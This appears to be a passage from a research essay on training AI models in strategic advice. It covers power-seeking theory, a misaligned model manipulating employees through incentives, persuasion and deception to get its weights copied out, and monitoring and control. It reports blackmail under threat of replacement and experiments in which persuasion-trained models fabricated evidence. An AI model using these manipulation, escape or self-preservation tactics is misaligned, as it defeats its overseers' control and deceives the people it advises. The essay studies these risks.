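Alexander Turner and colleagues offered a mathematical argument in 2021, which Thorstad examines in detail. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. They define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

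Here $R$ is a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can collect from $s$ onwards. $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite when the agent values later rewards almost as much as immediate ones. The formula therefore measures how well placed an agent is before anyone knows which reward function it has.

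As a made-up example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and later settle permanently in state B or C. The rewards for shutdown, B and C are 0, 1 and 2 in an unknown order. Shutdown then has a power of 1, the average reward. Staying on has a power of 5/3, because the agent can choose the better of B and C, which is worth 2 in two-thirds of cases and 1 in the rest. A sufficiently patient agent would choose to stay on in four of the six possible orders.

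Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. If one state offers all the options of another, apart from relabelling, it tends to have at least as much power. Moving towards the larger set of options also tends to be optimal if the agent can't reach either set another way. Here "tends" means that when the rewards are shuffled among the states, at least as many arrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Shutdown is often a single state with no exit in these models, so most arrangements favour avoiding it.

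Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to agents that don't act optimally. It covers a wide range of decision-makers that someone can direct toward different outcomes by changing a setting. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the theory to trained models and predicts that, for most reward functions, they tend to seek power insofar as they optimise the reward used in training. A model trained on rubric scores may not optimise those scores, because it can give high-scoring answers without planning its conduct around getting them.

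#### Objections, and what survives them

Thorstad objects that these theorems are about keeping options open, whereas the danger comes from disempowering people. An agent could equally well put itself in a strong position in order to save the whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same counting argument implies that the agent would prefer to go there under most reward functions. Developers could then make a dangerous agent safe by offering it Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike, then counting states is also a poor way to predict the agent's attitude to shutdown.

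His remaining objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has. If it values shutdown at 3 and nothing else above 2, it will shut down, no matter how many rearrangements of those numbers would have made it stay on. The rearrangements matter only if training could easily have produced one of them, and the theorems do not show that it could.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks there is some truth in the claim that they will. He models agents that choose among branches of a decision tree to maximise expected utility, with utilities set by a random process that favours no outcome in advance. One situation gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney proves that, on several precise versions of this definition, an agent with random utilities is at least as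 likely to choose more power as less, and on some versions more likely.

But no such definition can rank every pair of options. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that likes three outcomes and hates the fourth does better with the first option, because it can rule out the fourth. An agent that cares about only one outcome does better with the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Predicting which option an agent will choose therefore requires knowing something about its goals.

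Such knowledge matters less when an agent could gain near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. According to Tarsney, almost any expected-utility maximiser would find that tempting unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt had too many downsides. If the agent faces many strong rivals and bids for power are risky, instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what it will do.

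The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a way to see what strategic training could change. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he considers when an AI would find it rational to "go rogue" by seeking power in ways nobody intended. A simplified formula combines the factors he lists. The AI makes the attempt if

$$p(A-I)-(1-p)F>S$$

where $p$ is its chance of success, $A$ is how much it values the power, $I$ is how much it dislikes what it must do to get it, $F$ is how bad failure would be, and $S$ is how satisfied it would be with its best alternative. Take invented values of 100 for $A$, 20 for $I$, 50 for $F$ and 30 for $S$. The attempt is worthwhile once $p$ exceeds about 0.62. Training that raised $p$ from 0.4 to 0.7 would make the model dangerous without altering its values at all. If its scruples were stronger, with $I$ at 70, even certain success would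 not be enough.

Scruples might also constrain a model less as it gets better at strategy, because it can find more routes to power and look for one it considers acceptable. A model also has to think of going rogue before it can choose to, and training that rewards a wide search through possible plans makes it more likely to think of it. The instrumental convergence argument therefore gives some reason to worry about strategic training, especially for models that could come close to absolute power, but it does not show that an ordinary adviser would want to take over.

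Carlsmith also thinks people could get a lot of useful intellectual work from AIs that lack some of the conditions for power-seeking, such as AIs that care only about the near future. An AI political adviser fits this description less easily, because it has to understand how people gain and keep power. But it can give advice about the next ten years without having its own goals for that period.

### Advice as a way to influence overseers

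Thorstad doubts that language models will have aims extreme enough to justify disempowering people, partly because the models understand ordinary morality. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of how it would behave. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) cites tests by Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84 percent of simulated scenarios where it faced replacement.

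Dassanayake and colleagues consider a misaligned model that an AI company uses internally. The model wants to escape the company's restrictions, perhaps by having its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, copied to an outside server. It could attack the software, but employees still make the final decisions, and security researchers often regard people as the weakest part of a system. The model could manipulate them in three main ways:

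- **Incentives:** it offers a reward or makes a threat. It might promise an ambitious employee a share of future gains.
- **Persuasion:** it uses arguments that look sound, or exploits emotions and biases. It might convince an employee that it deserves moral consideration and that the restrictions are cruel.
- **Deception:** it states something false, or leaves out evidence that points the other way.

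An attack can also build up over many conversations. A model that assists with safety research might first earn trust by being useful, then present each request for wider access as a way to speed up the work. It could adapt its arguments to each researcher until several were defending its requests, believing they were making AI safer. The company would find it much harder to reverse a change in its staff's beliefs than to patch faulty software.

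In 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues thought that the models available then were unlikely to be capable of advanced attacks of this kind. A company could therefore defend its use of a model by showing that it lacked the abilities such attacks require, including strategic planning, awareness of its own situation, and an understanding of what other people believe and want. Training in strategic advice would improve the model's planning and probably its understanding of people, so the company would need another way to defend using it.

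One alternative is control, which means preventing harm even if the model attempts it. The company can monitor conversations for signs of manipulation, restrict how information passes between the model and employees, and train them to resist it. The company could also try to show that the model is trustworthy, but current methods are largely inadequate. For example, a model might behave well in a staged test because it recognises the test.

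Monitoring is especially hard when the model's job is to advise. Every summary omits something and every recommendation is meant to influence a decision, so a reviewer has to work out whether an omission served the reader or the model. *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’* recommends that early advanced AIs give reasoning people can check instead of intuitive judgments they must take on trust. This would still allow some strategic training, since the essay counts methodical generals and planners as careful reasoners. But a model could write a persuasive justification for a conclusion it reached some other way, and a rubric grader that saw only the justification might reward it.

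Developers could also limit the model to answering questions, with no access to money, outside accounts or its own weights. It would then need a person to carry out each step of a plan, and that person could consult someone else first. Gooen favours tight restrictions of this kind because good judgment does not require much freedom to act. These restrictions would do more to prevent theft and sabotage than to prevent manipulation, which can require only conversation. They are also easy to undo because, as Tarsney points out, people can place a language model inside a larger system that carries out its plans automatically.

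Some people who want AI advisers share this concern. One early proposal was for a system that would forecast the results of each course of action, so that people and governments could choose better. The proposal also noted that misaligned agents could use such forecasts, and called for research into whether developers should speed up the technology or avoid it. One suggested safeguard was for the system to look for even tiny risks of catastrophe. If 1,000 people each took an independent 0.1 percent risk of ending humanity, there would be about a 63 percent chance that at least one of them did so. When the system found such a risk, it could refuse to help, alert its developers and try to talk the user out of the plan, perhaps with a vivid story of how it might end. This safeguard would require developers to make the system highly persuasive and trust it to decide when to use that persuasion.

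## The case for shaping the skill, and where the three views part

Some people want developers to train strategic judgment but to choose which parts of it a model learns and how people will use it. They disagree about what developers should choose.

### Tools for people who make plans

In December 2025, one participant in an online discussion called making AI better at strategy a "double-edged blade" that might be of the highest importance but was riskier than making AI better at philosophy. Another replied that developers could avoid some of the trade-off by deliberately building tools that help human groups improve their own strategy. A ministry, for example, would get software that makes its staff better planners, and the staff would still write the plan.

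Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes three tools of this kind. The first makes forecasts. It turns a loose question, such as how good British AI will be in two years, into several precise ones, then uses comparable past cases and recent information to estimate probabilities. The second plays out scenarios. Given a situation and a proposed action, it simulates the main actors' decisions step by step, while a "game master" model judges their effects. After hundreds of runs, it reports the common outcomes and the turning points. The third gathers public information about something a company or politician has done and lists the likely motives, which would make self-serving conduct easier to spot.

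The minister from the earlier example could run her reform with and without a pilot region and see where the outcomes differ, but she would still have to choose between the two versions.

Much of a tool's skill can also come from outside the model. Developers usually surround a forecasting model with a scaffold, a program that directs its searches and combines several of its estimates. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of contests on the forecasting platform Metaculus, the five best scaffolded bots of autumn 2025 beat a baseline without a scaffold by 5 to 11 points per question. New models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold added as much as roughly nine months of model progress. A misaligned model working elsewhere in a company would not automatically have that scaffold, though it might write its own if it were good at programming.

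But the model inside the tool still needs strategic skill. A scenario simulator is useful only if it predicts how rivals will respond, and Forethought suggests having it search for points where a small change could swing the outcome. A minister who has found such a point will want help acting on it. She might ask the system to draft a letter to a wavering member, then send it, then watch for the reply and adjust the plan. Each request is reasonable, but by the last one the tool has become an agent. A ministry that has a person approve every step will also move more slowly than a rival that does not.

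Forethought warns that the tools could help people make plans that benefit them at everyone else's expense. If forecasts keep improving with more computing power, rich users could also outmanoeuvre poorer ones. Forethought thinks the tools are most likely to do good if many people have them, but expects the main early users to be governments, companies and other organisations. Its best guess is that building them would help overall, though it says this judgement is worth revisiting.

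The tools might also make people worse at strategy. A reader of Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* who had worked in scenario planning wrote that the main value of scenario planning often comes from getting the relevant people in a room to think about the future. Officials who receive four finished options lose that practice, and people with local knowledge aren't there to suggest others.

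### Habits of good judgment

A second approach is to train the habits that psychologists associate with wisdom. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) define wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that are hard to solve by calculation. The values at stake may not be comparable on one scale, the possible outcomes may be impossible to list, or the situation may be unprecedented.

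Some of these strategies propose an action, and they include rules of thumb, stories about how a situation will unfold, and formal methods such as risk scores. They often conflict. The minister may believe both that she should act while her opponents are divided and that she should never force a vote she might lose. She then needs what Johnson and colleagues call metacognitive strategies, which she can use to manage the others by seeking missing information, choosing between conflicting suggestions and checking that the result is plausible. Six habits help with this: knowing the limits of one's knowledge, deferring to people who know more, imagining several ways events could go, noticing how a case differs from earlier ones, seeking other perspectives, and balancing people's interests.

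Plain goal pursuit means taking a goal as given and looking for the action that best achieves it. Wisdom, on this account, also covers cases where the goal is unclear or people's goals conflict. A wise reasoner compares rival interpretations of the situation without assuming that one must be correct. Johnson and colleagues therefore want to align AI systems with the right strategies instead of the "right" values. For example, an AI might hold back from an action that could be harmful under even one of several conflicting human norms. To follow that rule, it would have to learn the norms and not be too sure it had understood them.

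One of their own examples shows how hard it is to maintain the separation. Ron, a political consultant, imagines that his candidate has lost the election and considers what might have caused it. This is good judgment, and it also makes him better at winning. A scheming model could likewise imagine that its overseers had caught it and work out which step had exposed it. Knowing the limits of its knowledge would help it decide when to wait, and taking other people's perspectives would help it predict them. Only the habit of balancing interests requires a model to give other people's interests any weight, and even then a model could learn to identify those interests without caring about them.

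Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that people with these habits care more about the common good, and suggest that wise AI might too, though they call this speculation. One possible reason they give for the link in people is that someone who deals with the same partners repeatedly, or has a reputation to protect, may do best by putting the common good first. This reason would not apply in the most dangerous case, a model that expected to gain lasting control, because such a model would not need anyone's future goodwill. Johnson and colleagues leave open whether people could turn wise AI to malicious ends, and whether greater wisdom would make that problem better or worse.

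### Sorting capabilities by their danger

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues that governments should influence which AI capabilities arrive first. It responds to proposals to put all of the most advanced AI development under one international project. Forethought objects that such a project would block the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous ones.

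Forethought's alternative would give the project a monopoly only on training that uses more than a set amount of computing power and also aims at automating AI research, designing chips, or producing potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could continue with everything else. Governments would encourage the most helpful work with grants, prizes and advance promises to buy systems that reach a given standard. Forethought's list of helpful capabilities includes forecasting, policy advice, ethical deliberation, rapid teaching and finding deals that benefit every side. Forethought hopes that systems superhuman in these fields alone, as chess programs are in chess, will exist before more dangerous AI does.

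Strategic advice is among the capabilities Forethought wants to speed up. It worries most about automated AI research, because recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Better policy advice would not accelerate AI progress so directly. But this sorting depends on how people intend to use each capability, and the skills needed to make beneficial plans can also be used to make harmful ones.

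Forethought also observes that a country can benefit when its rival has certain capabilities. This suggests a better test for strategic skills, which is whether a government would be glad if its rival had them too. It should be glad if the rival also had a system that found treaties both sides preferred, but less glad if the system predicted when a tired envoy would give way. Developers could favour tasks that teach the first kind of skill, such as negotiations where the score depends on what both parties gain, although a model would still learn a good deal about its counterpart from them.

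Enforcement would be difficult. Forethought thinks inspectors could oversee the few companies able to afford such large training runs. It also thinks the rules need not define every banned capability exactly, just as laws against financial fraud need not define every kind of fraud. It is less sure that anyone could stop outsiders from fine-tuning a permitted model (training it further) until it had a prohibited capability. One reader doubted that anyone could draw a clear line around AI that does AI research, and dangerous strategy would be even harder to define.

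### Whether the skill will arrive anyway

All of these arguments assume that a developer's choice affects how much strategic skill AI systems end up with. If ordinary commercial training will supply the skill anyway, a safety project that trains it adds little danger and little benefit. A simple formula shows what depends on this:

$$\text{effect of the project} = d\,(b-h)+c$$

Here $d$ is the number of months by which the project brings the skill forward, and $b$ and $h$ are the benefit and harm per month of having the skill early. The value of any lasting change in the kind of skill models have, such as a greater readiness to admit ignorance, is $c$.

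With invented values of 4 for $b$, 6 for $h$ and 3 for $c$, the project's effect is +1 if it is one month ahead of commercial training and −21 if it is twelve months ahead. Someone who thinks strategic skill does more harm than good could therefore support shaping it when companies are about to supply it, and oppose the same project when they are not. However, the formula treats every month alike, and even a short head start could matter a great deal if governments made a decisive choice about AI during it.

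Johnson and colleagues rely on a similar comparison. They concede that building wise AI would add risk if the alternative were to halt all AI progress, but they think building it is clearly better than the present course, in which companies advance capabilities quickly without making AI wise.

#### Reasons to expect supply or neglect

Goldhaber expects strategic competence largely to track general capability, which would make $d$ small. He does not expect companies to produce, by default, advisers whose reasoning different people can check and trust. Producing such advisers would take deliberate work on auditing, validation and institutions, so in his view $c$ could still be large.

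Companies also have a financial reason to supply at least some of the skill. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports meeting a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events.

The opposing view is that companies neglect whatever they cannot easily score. A reader of Goldhaber's *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* pointed out that models learn less from each example than people do and make up for it by training on more examples. The reader then asked whether anyone could improve reasoning in fields with little data, such as long-term strategy, without greatly raising general AI capabilities. Goldhaber replied that it might take large investments in examples of good reasoning on unclear questions, or elaborate scaffolds around existing models.

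Commercial training might even damage the skill. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* notes that training on checkable answers usually gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so a model can raise its score by guessing. On factual questions about people, OpenAI's o3 model made up answers 33 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for its predecessor, o1. The essay proposes testing versions of a model saved earlier in training. If one of them gave better advice, a developer could improve its advisers with little or no extra training in strategy. But training on checkable answers also teaches models to check their steps and sustain a long argument, and careful prompting may recover some of the variety in ideas that models lose during training.

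#### What the forecasting contests show

Forecasting offers the best recent evidence on supply. Metaculus regularly compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last two gaps were not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result from a separate contest in July 2026. However, the institute had to extrapolate the performance of the superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records, from predictions they made in 2024.

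General models account for much of this progress. *AI forecasting in 2026* found that the main difference between strong and weak bots was whether they used a leading general model, in the first four Metaculus tournaments. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. These results support Goldhaber's expectation, at least for forecasting.

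Targeted training still helped in one case. The forecasting company Mantic used RL to train gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, until it matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro on past forecasting questions. The early-handoff argument depends on special training making up for lower general ability, as it did here. But Mantic is a commercial company, so its result also suggests that businesses will do such training without a safety project.

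Forecasting is an unusually easy part of strategy to train because forecasts can soon be checked against events. The 297 scored questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament were all due to resolve between January and May. A minister choosing between plans needs to know what would happen under each, but nobody will observe the result of the plan she rejects.

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely something is if something else happens. About a year later, in November 2026, experts told him that AI was probably still worse at these than the best human forecasters and would improve gradually.

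Even a good conditional forecast may not show what a minister's choice would cause. A party might win an election because the economy is already weak, and the economy could then do badly even if the party did nothing to harm it. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

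Forecasts about AI have also been poor, which matters because AI is the subject on which supporters of strategic training most want advice. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, but AI solved one in September.

Outside forecasting, the evidence is thinner. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College* tested commercial AI on the college's final oral examination. The AI showed strategic knowledge at the level the exam measures, but not the judgment and reasoning that the college expects of senior officers. This result and the weak strategic judgment that METR found in companies' agents suggest that commercial training is improving the easily scored parts of strategy first. A safety project would probably change little by training short-term forecasting, but could do much more good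 or harm by training long-term judgment.

#### When safety training becomes ordinary training

A project to shape the skill may also lose control of how others use its work. Some safety researchers build RL environments, which are sets of tasks with a way of scoring them, and sell them to AI companies. One critic expects most of these to serve as general capability data. For instance, a task that teaches a model to navigate Wikipedia might be sold as a way to reduce false statements but would mostly make the model more capable.

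Another researcher thinks the practice does more good than harm. If models seldom lie or exceed their instructions by accident, overseers can treat each lapse as a serious warning. Today, a scheming model's sabotage could be mistaken for an ordinary error.

The critic's worry applies especially to strategic training because a buyer can edit the scoring. A company that bought the minister's exercise could delete the penalty for deception and the points for reversible steps, but keep the points for foreseeing opponents' replies. The project would then have made the skill arrive sooner without the lasting change that justified doing so. Selling access to a finished tool would avoid this, but would do less to change how companies train their own models.

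### The questions that remain

The three positions now depend largely on four factual questions:

- **What does the reward teach?** A model might learn to judge situations better, or it might learn to deceive its audience and please its grader. Deliberate training is much harder to defend if the second is common.
- **What transfers?** Training a model to advise other people may or may not make it better at pursuing aims of its own. The more it does, the stronger the case for holding back.
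- **What does caution training achieve?** Shaping depends on whether a model trained to prefer careful, reversible plans still prefers them when it acts for itself, or merely learns to sound careful.
- **Who benefits?** Malicious users may gain more or less uplift than the people defending against them.

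## What models learn when they are rewarded for changing minds

Persuasion is one of the few parts of strategic advice that trainers can score quickly. A legislator can state her opinion before and after a conversation, and the change can serve as an outcome reward. Several research groups have trained models on rewards like this, mostly with other models as the listeners. The trained models became more persuasive and, where researchers checked, usually less honest.

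### A prosecutor rewarded for belief in guilt

The most detailed of these experiments is the Old Bailey trial game in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, which Boyi Wei, Ruta Desai, Peter Henderson and Wenyue Hua published in October 2026. Each of its 1,221 games is based on a real criminal trial from between 1674 and 1913 and gives the prosecutor a fixed list of evidence. An auditor can check every claim against that list, which is much harder in an open-ended debate. Wei and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 1,121 of the games and kept 100 for testing. A larger Qwen model, which stayed unchanged during training, played the juror.

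A game has three turns. In each, the prosecutor makes an argument and the juror replies with its current probability that the defendant is guilty. A neutral juror starts at 0.5. A stubborn juror starts at 0.1, with instructions to discount vague or merely rhetorical arguments. Written out, the prosecutor's reward is

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's starting probability, $\mu_3$ is its probability after the third turn, and $r_f$ is the format score.

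After 100 training steps, both models moved the stubborn juror by 0.86 on average, up from 0.49 for the smaller model and 0.37 for the larger one. A juror that starts at 0.1 and moves by 0.86 ends up almost certain of guilt. Over the same training, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The smaller model fabricated more often when it had trained against the stubborn juror, doing so in nearly all games, compared with 73 percent when it had trained against the neutral one.

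In one test case, two men are accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The real evidence was fairly strong, since a constable had found the clothes under a bed in a back room that one of the men unlocked. After the trained prosecutor's opening argument, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and noted that nobody had confessed or seen the theft. In the next turn, the prosecutor cited a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a pub. Neither was in the evidence list, and the case dates from before 1914, when pubs had no surveillance cameras. The prosecutor had identified what a doubtful listener still needed, as a good adviser must also do, but fabricated the evidence to provide it.

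Wei and colleagues also tested the same models on two tasks outside the training, as a seller persuading a buyer to view a house and as a nutritionist persuading a patient to change habits. Both models made substantially more false claims than before the courtroom training, and the larger model's count more than doubled. The effect transferred from one kind of persuasion to another, but these tests do not show whether a model that learned to advise someone else would become less honest in its own affairs.

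The auditor, another model, looked for 42 persuasion strategies, of which Wei and colleagues class 31 as aligned and 11 as misaligned. The average number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25 percent. Besides false information, the largest increases were in misrepresenting real evidence and in "belief coercion", which means telling the juror what probability or verdict to reach. The aligned strategies include setting a short deadline to force a choice, appealing to guilt or fear, and using subtle cues to activate thoughts the listener may not notice. Many people would call some of these manipulation, so the count of misaligned strategies probably omits some manipulation.

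### Why the lies paid

To find out which strategies the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues collected 8,800 games in which the prosecutor had various instructions, including orders to use a particular strategy. They measured how strongly each strategy was associated with a higher final belief in guilt, controlling for how convincing the cases, models and instructions were. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with success. But logical appeals and anchoring, which means offering an early piece of information as a reference point, were also associated with larger shifts in belief.

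The reward did not depend on whether the prosecutor used a sound inference or an invented witness, so an honest prosecutor could have earned high rewards too. Training could reinforce whichever rewarded behaviour the model found most easily. These correlations don't prove that each strategy caused the juror to change its mind, but the same three misaligned strategies grew most during training, which is some evidence that they did.

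The game also made lying unusually safe for the prosecutor. The juror was told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that whatever it revealed was always true. The juror couldn't see the evidence list, and there was no defence lawyer to object. By contrast, a minister who invented a cost estimate would face an opposition with its own researchers. The rate of fabrication in the game is therefore a poor estimate of what training in a more realistic setting would produce.

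The prosecutor's instructions required it to be honest about what it presented and described wrongful convictions as bad for the prosecution. But the reward included neither consideration, and during 100 steps of training the model's behaviour followed the reward. A developer who instructs an adviser to be honest and then rewards it for changing minds should expect the instruction to have less effect as training continues.

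### Lies and mistakes

A model that makes a false claim may be lying, or it may not have noticed that the claim is false. To tell which, Wei and colleagues took 100 fabricated claims from each of the start, middle and end of a model's training. They then asked the model, as it was at each stage, whether each claim was a fact about the case. They asked the question sometimes by itself and sometimes during the trial, just before the point where the prosecutor had made the claim.

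Fabrications from late in training were easier to recognise, which suggests that they had become more blatant. Yet the model got worse at recognising fabrications as training went on, including ones it would have caught at the start. It also made more mistakes when it was questioned mid-trial. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication was deception and some was honest error, and that the pressure of the role made the errors more common.

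People who rely on an AI adviser may find its honest errors harder to guard against than its lies. A company can question a model about its claims or look for signs of deception, but neither check helps if the model can no longer distinguish facts from its own fabrications.

### Rules, examples and penalties

Wei and colleagues then tried to keep the persuasiveness and remove the dishonesty. They first made the rules clearer by giving the prosecutor definitions of all 42 strategies and forbidding the 11 misaligned ones. Before any reinforcement learning, this reduced misaligned strategies by 6 percent in the smaller model and 14 percent in the larger one.

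They also trained some models to imitate good examples first. To get these examples, they generated arguments for 200 trials and kept the 614 games in which the auditor found no misaligned strategy. When the examples came from the models' own earlier games, misaligned strategies fell by 19 percent in the smaller model and 27 percent in the larger one. With examples from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, they fell by 45 percent in the smaller model and 16 percent in the larger one.

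These gains faded once the models trained on the juror's belief again, although the models that had copied GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat more honest than the others. In its written reasoning for one game, the prosecutor listed the rules it was about to follow, including making no false claims. It then broke that rule, which the reward gave it no reason to follow, by giving a letter a date and a history of verification that nothing in the evidence supported.

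#### Charging for each misaligned strategy

A more direct remedy was to change the reward. An auditing model checked each game for the 11 misaligned strategies, and the prosecutor lost 0.3 for each one it found:

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f - 0.3\sum_{k} x_k$$

Here $x_k$ is 1 if misaligned strategy $k$ appears anywhere in the game and 0 otherwise. The table applies the formula to an invented game with a stubborn juror, so $\mu_0$ is 0.1. Every answer has the correct format, so $r_f$ is 1.

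| Prosecutor's approach | Final belief | Misaligned strategies | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues from the real evidence | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Invents a witness and dictates the verdict | 0.97 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| Invents a witness | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Invents five witnesses | 0.97 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.67 |

The honest argument gets the lowest reward when there is no penalty. Adding the penalty moves it ahead of the argument that combines fabrication with coercion, but it still scores below the one that uses only fabrication. A misaligned strategy still increases the prosecutor's reward whenever it adds more than 0.3 to the juror's belief. The penalty applies once per strategy, however often the prosecutor uses it, so after the first false witness, the other four add no further penalty. If the auditor misses a strategy half the time,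 the expected penalty is only 0.15.

In the real experiment, the penalty worked better against coercion than against distortion, the group that includes fabrication. This may be partly because telling the juror what to conclude probably adds little to a strong case, while an invented confession can make a weak one much stronger. The next table shows how the models changed over 200 steps of training with the penalty. All of them had the list of forbidden strategies.

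| Model | Examples copied first | Misaligned strategies per game | Shift in juror's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | None | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | None | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | From GPT-5.4-mini | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| 8 billion parameters | From GPT-5.4-mini | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The models still became more persuasive, but by much less. In the original experiment, without the penalty or the list, the shift had grown by about 76 percent in the smaller model and 132 percent in the larger one. Good examples and the penalty worked better together than either alone, perhaps because the examples gave the model honest arguments it would have been slow to find by trial and error. Wei and colleagues compare the resulting balance between persuasion and honesty to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

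These figures warrant a little caution because the same Qwen model served as juror, as the source of the penalty and as the auditor that measured the results. A prosecutor could therefore have improved its score by learning what that model overlooks. Doctoral students reviewed the auditor's verdicts on 30 games, including some from penalised models, and agreed with 95 percent of them. But they could see the auditor's answers, which may have made them more likely to agree.

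The penalty also doesn't cover some kinds of unfairness. In the case of the sailor's bag, a prosecutor trained with the penalty used only real evidence and still brought the juror to 0.82 by the second turn. But in those two turns it left out the testimony of one defendant's wife, who said she had put the bag on her own bed and did not know how it had reached the back room. Omission is not among the 11 forbidden strategies. A prosecutor may be entitled to leave such things for the defence to raise, but a minister would expect her adviser to mention them.

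#### Teaching the model to recognise a fabrication

Training had made the models worse at spotting their own fabrications, so Wei and colleagues also tried to restore that ability. While a model trained to shift the juror's belief, it practised labelling statements as true or false. The statements were a mix of genuine evidence and fabrications from earlier games. To stop the model from relying on length or style, the researchers also included genuine evidence that had been reworded or had one detail changed.

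The models became almost perfect at the labelling, but used about as many misaligned strategies per game as before. The penalty made them use fewer misaligned strategies, but did not make them much better at recognising a fabrication. If a test showed that an adviser can tell good evidence from bad, we could therefore infer little about which kind it will use when a false claim would work better.

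### Customers, voters and followers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models for commercial and political success. Their models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. An audience of 20 characters, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, compared two messages at a time. El and Zou trained each model to imitate the message most of the audience preferred. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages.

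The experiments used two models with 8 billion parameters, one from the Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. GPT-4o then checked the messages for several kinds of misconduct. The table gives results for text feedback. "False claims" means misrepresentation of the product in the sales setting and disinformation in the other two.

| Setting | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Messages with false claims, before | After |
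|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The largest gain in popularity came with the largest increase in falsehood. In one post, the death toll from a bombing rose from at least 78 in the source article to 80. A sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful, as Wei and colleagues did, but again the instruction did not prevent falsehoods.

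But the pattern is weaker than in the courtroom. Misrepresentation appeared in about four more of Qwen's 1,024 test sales pitches, and those pitches won almost no additional customers. Llama's posts became more popular while containing fewer falsehoods. So rewarding popularity does not always lead to lying, and not every extra falsehood appears because it was rewarded. The effect may depend on whether a model can easily find an honest way to please its audience.

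Training also led to some changes that a fact-checker would not flag. Populist rhetoric increased in both models' campaign statements. One candidate was described as a "powerful defender of our Constitution" before training and as an opponent of the "radical progressive left's assault" on the Constitution afterward. Reading the new version could leave a voter worse off even if it contained no false statement.

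El and Zou tested one result on people by showing them pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained Llama model and one from the untrained model, and asking which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent, close to its success rate with the simulated customers. This is some evidence that the training's effect is not limited to persuading other models.

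### Persuading without saying anything false

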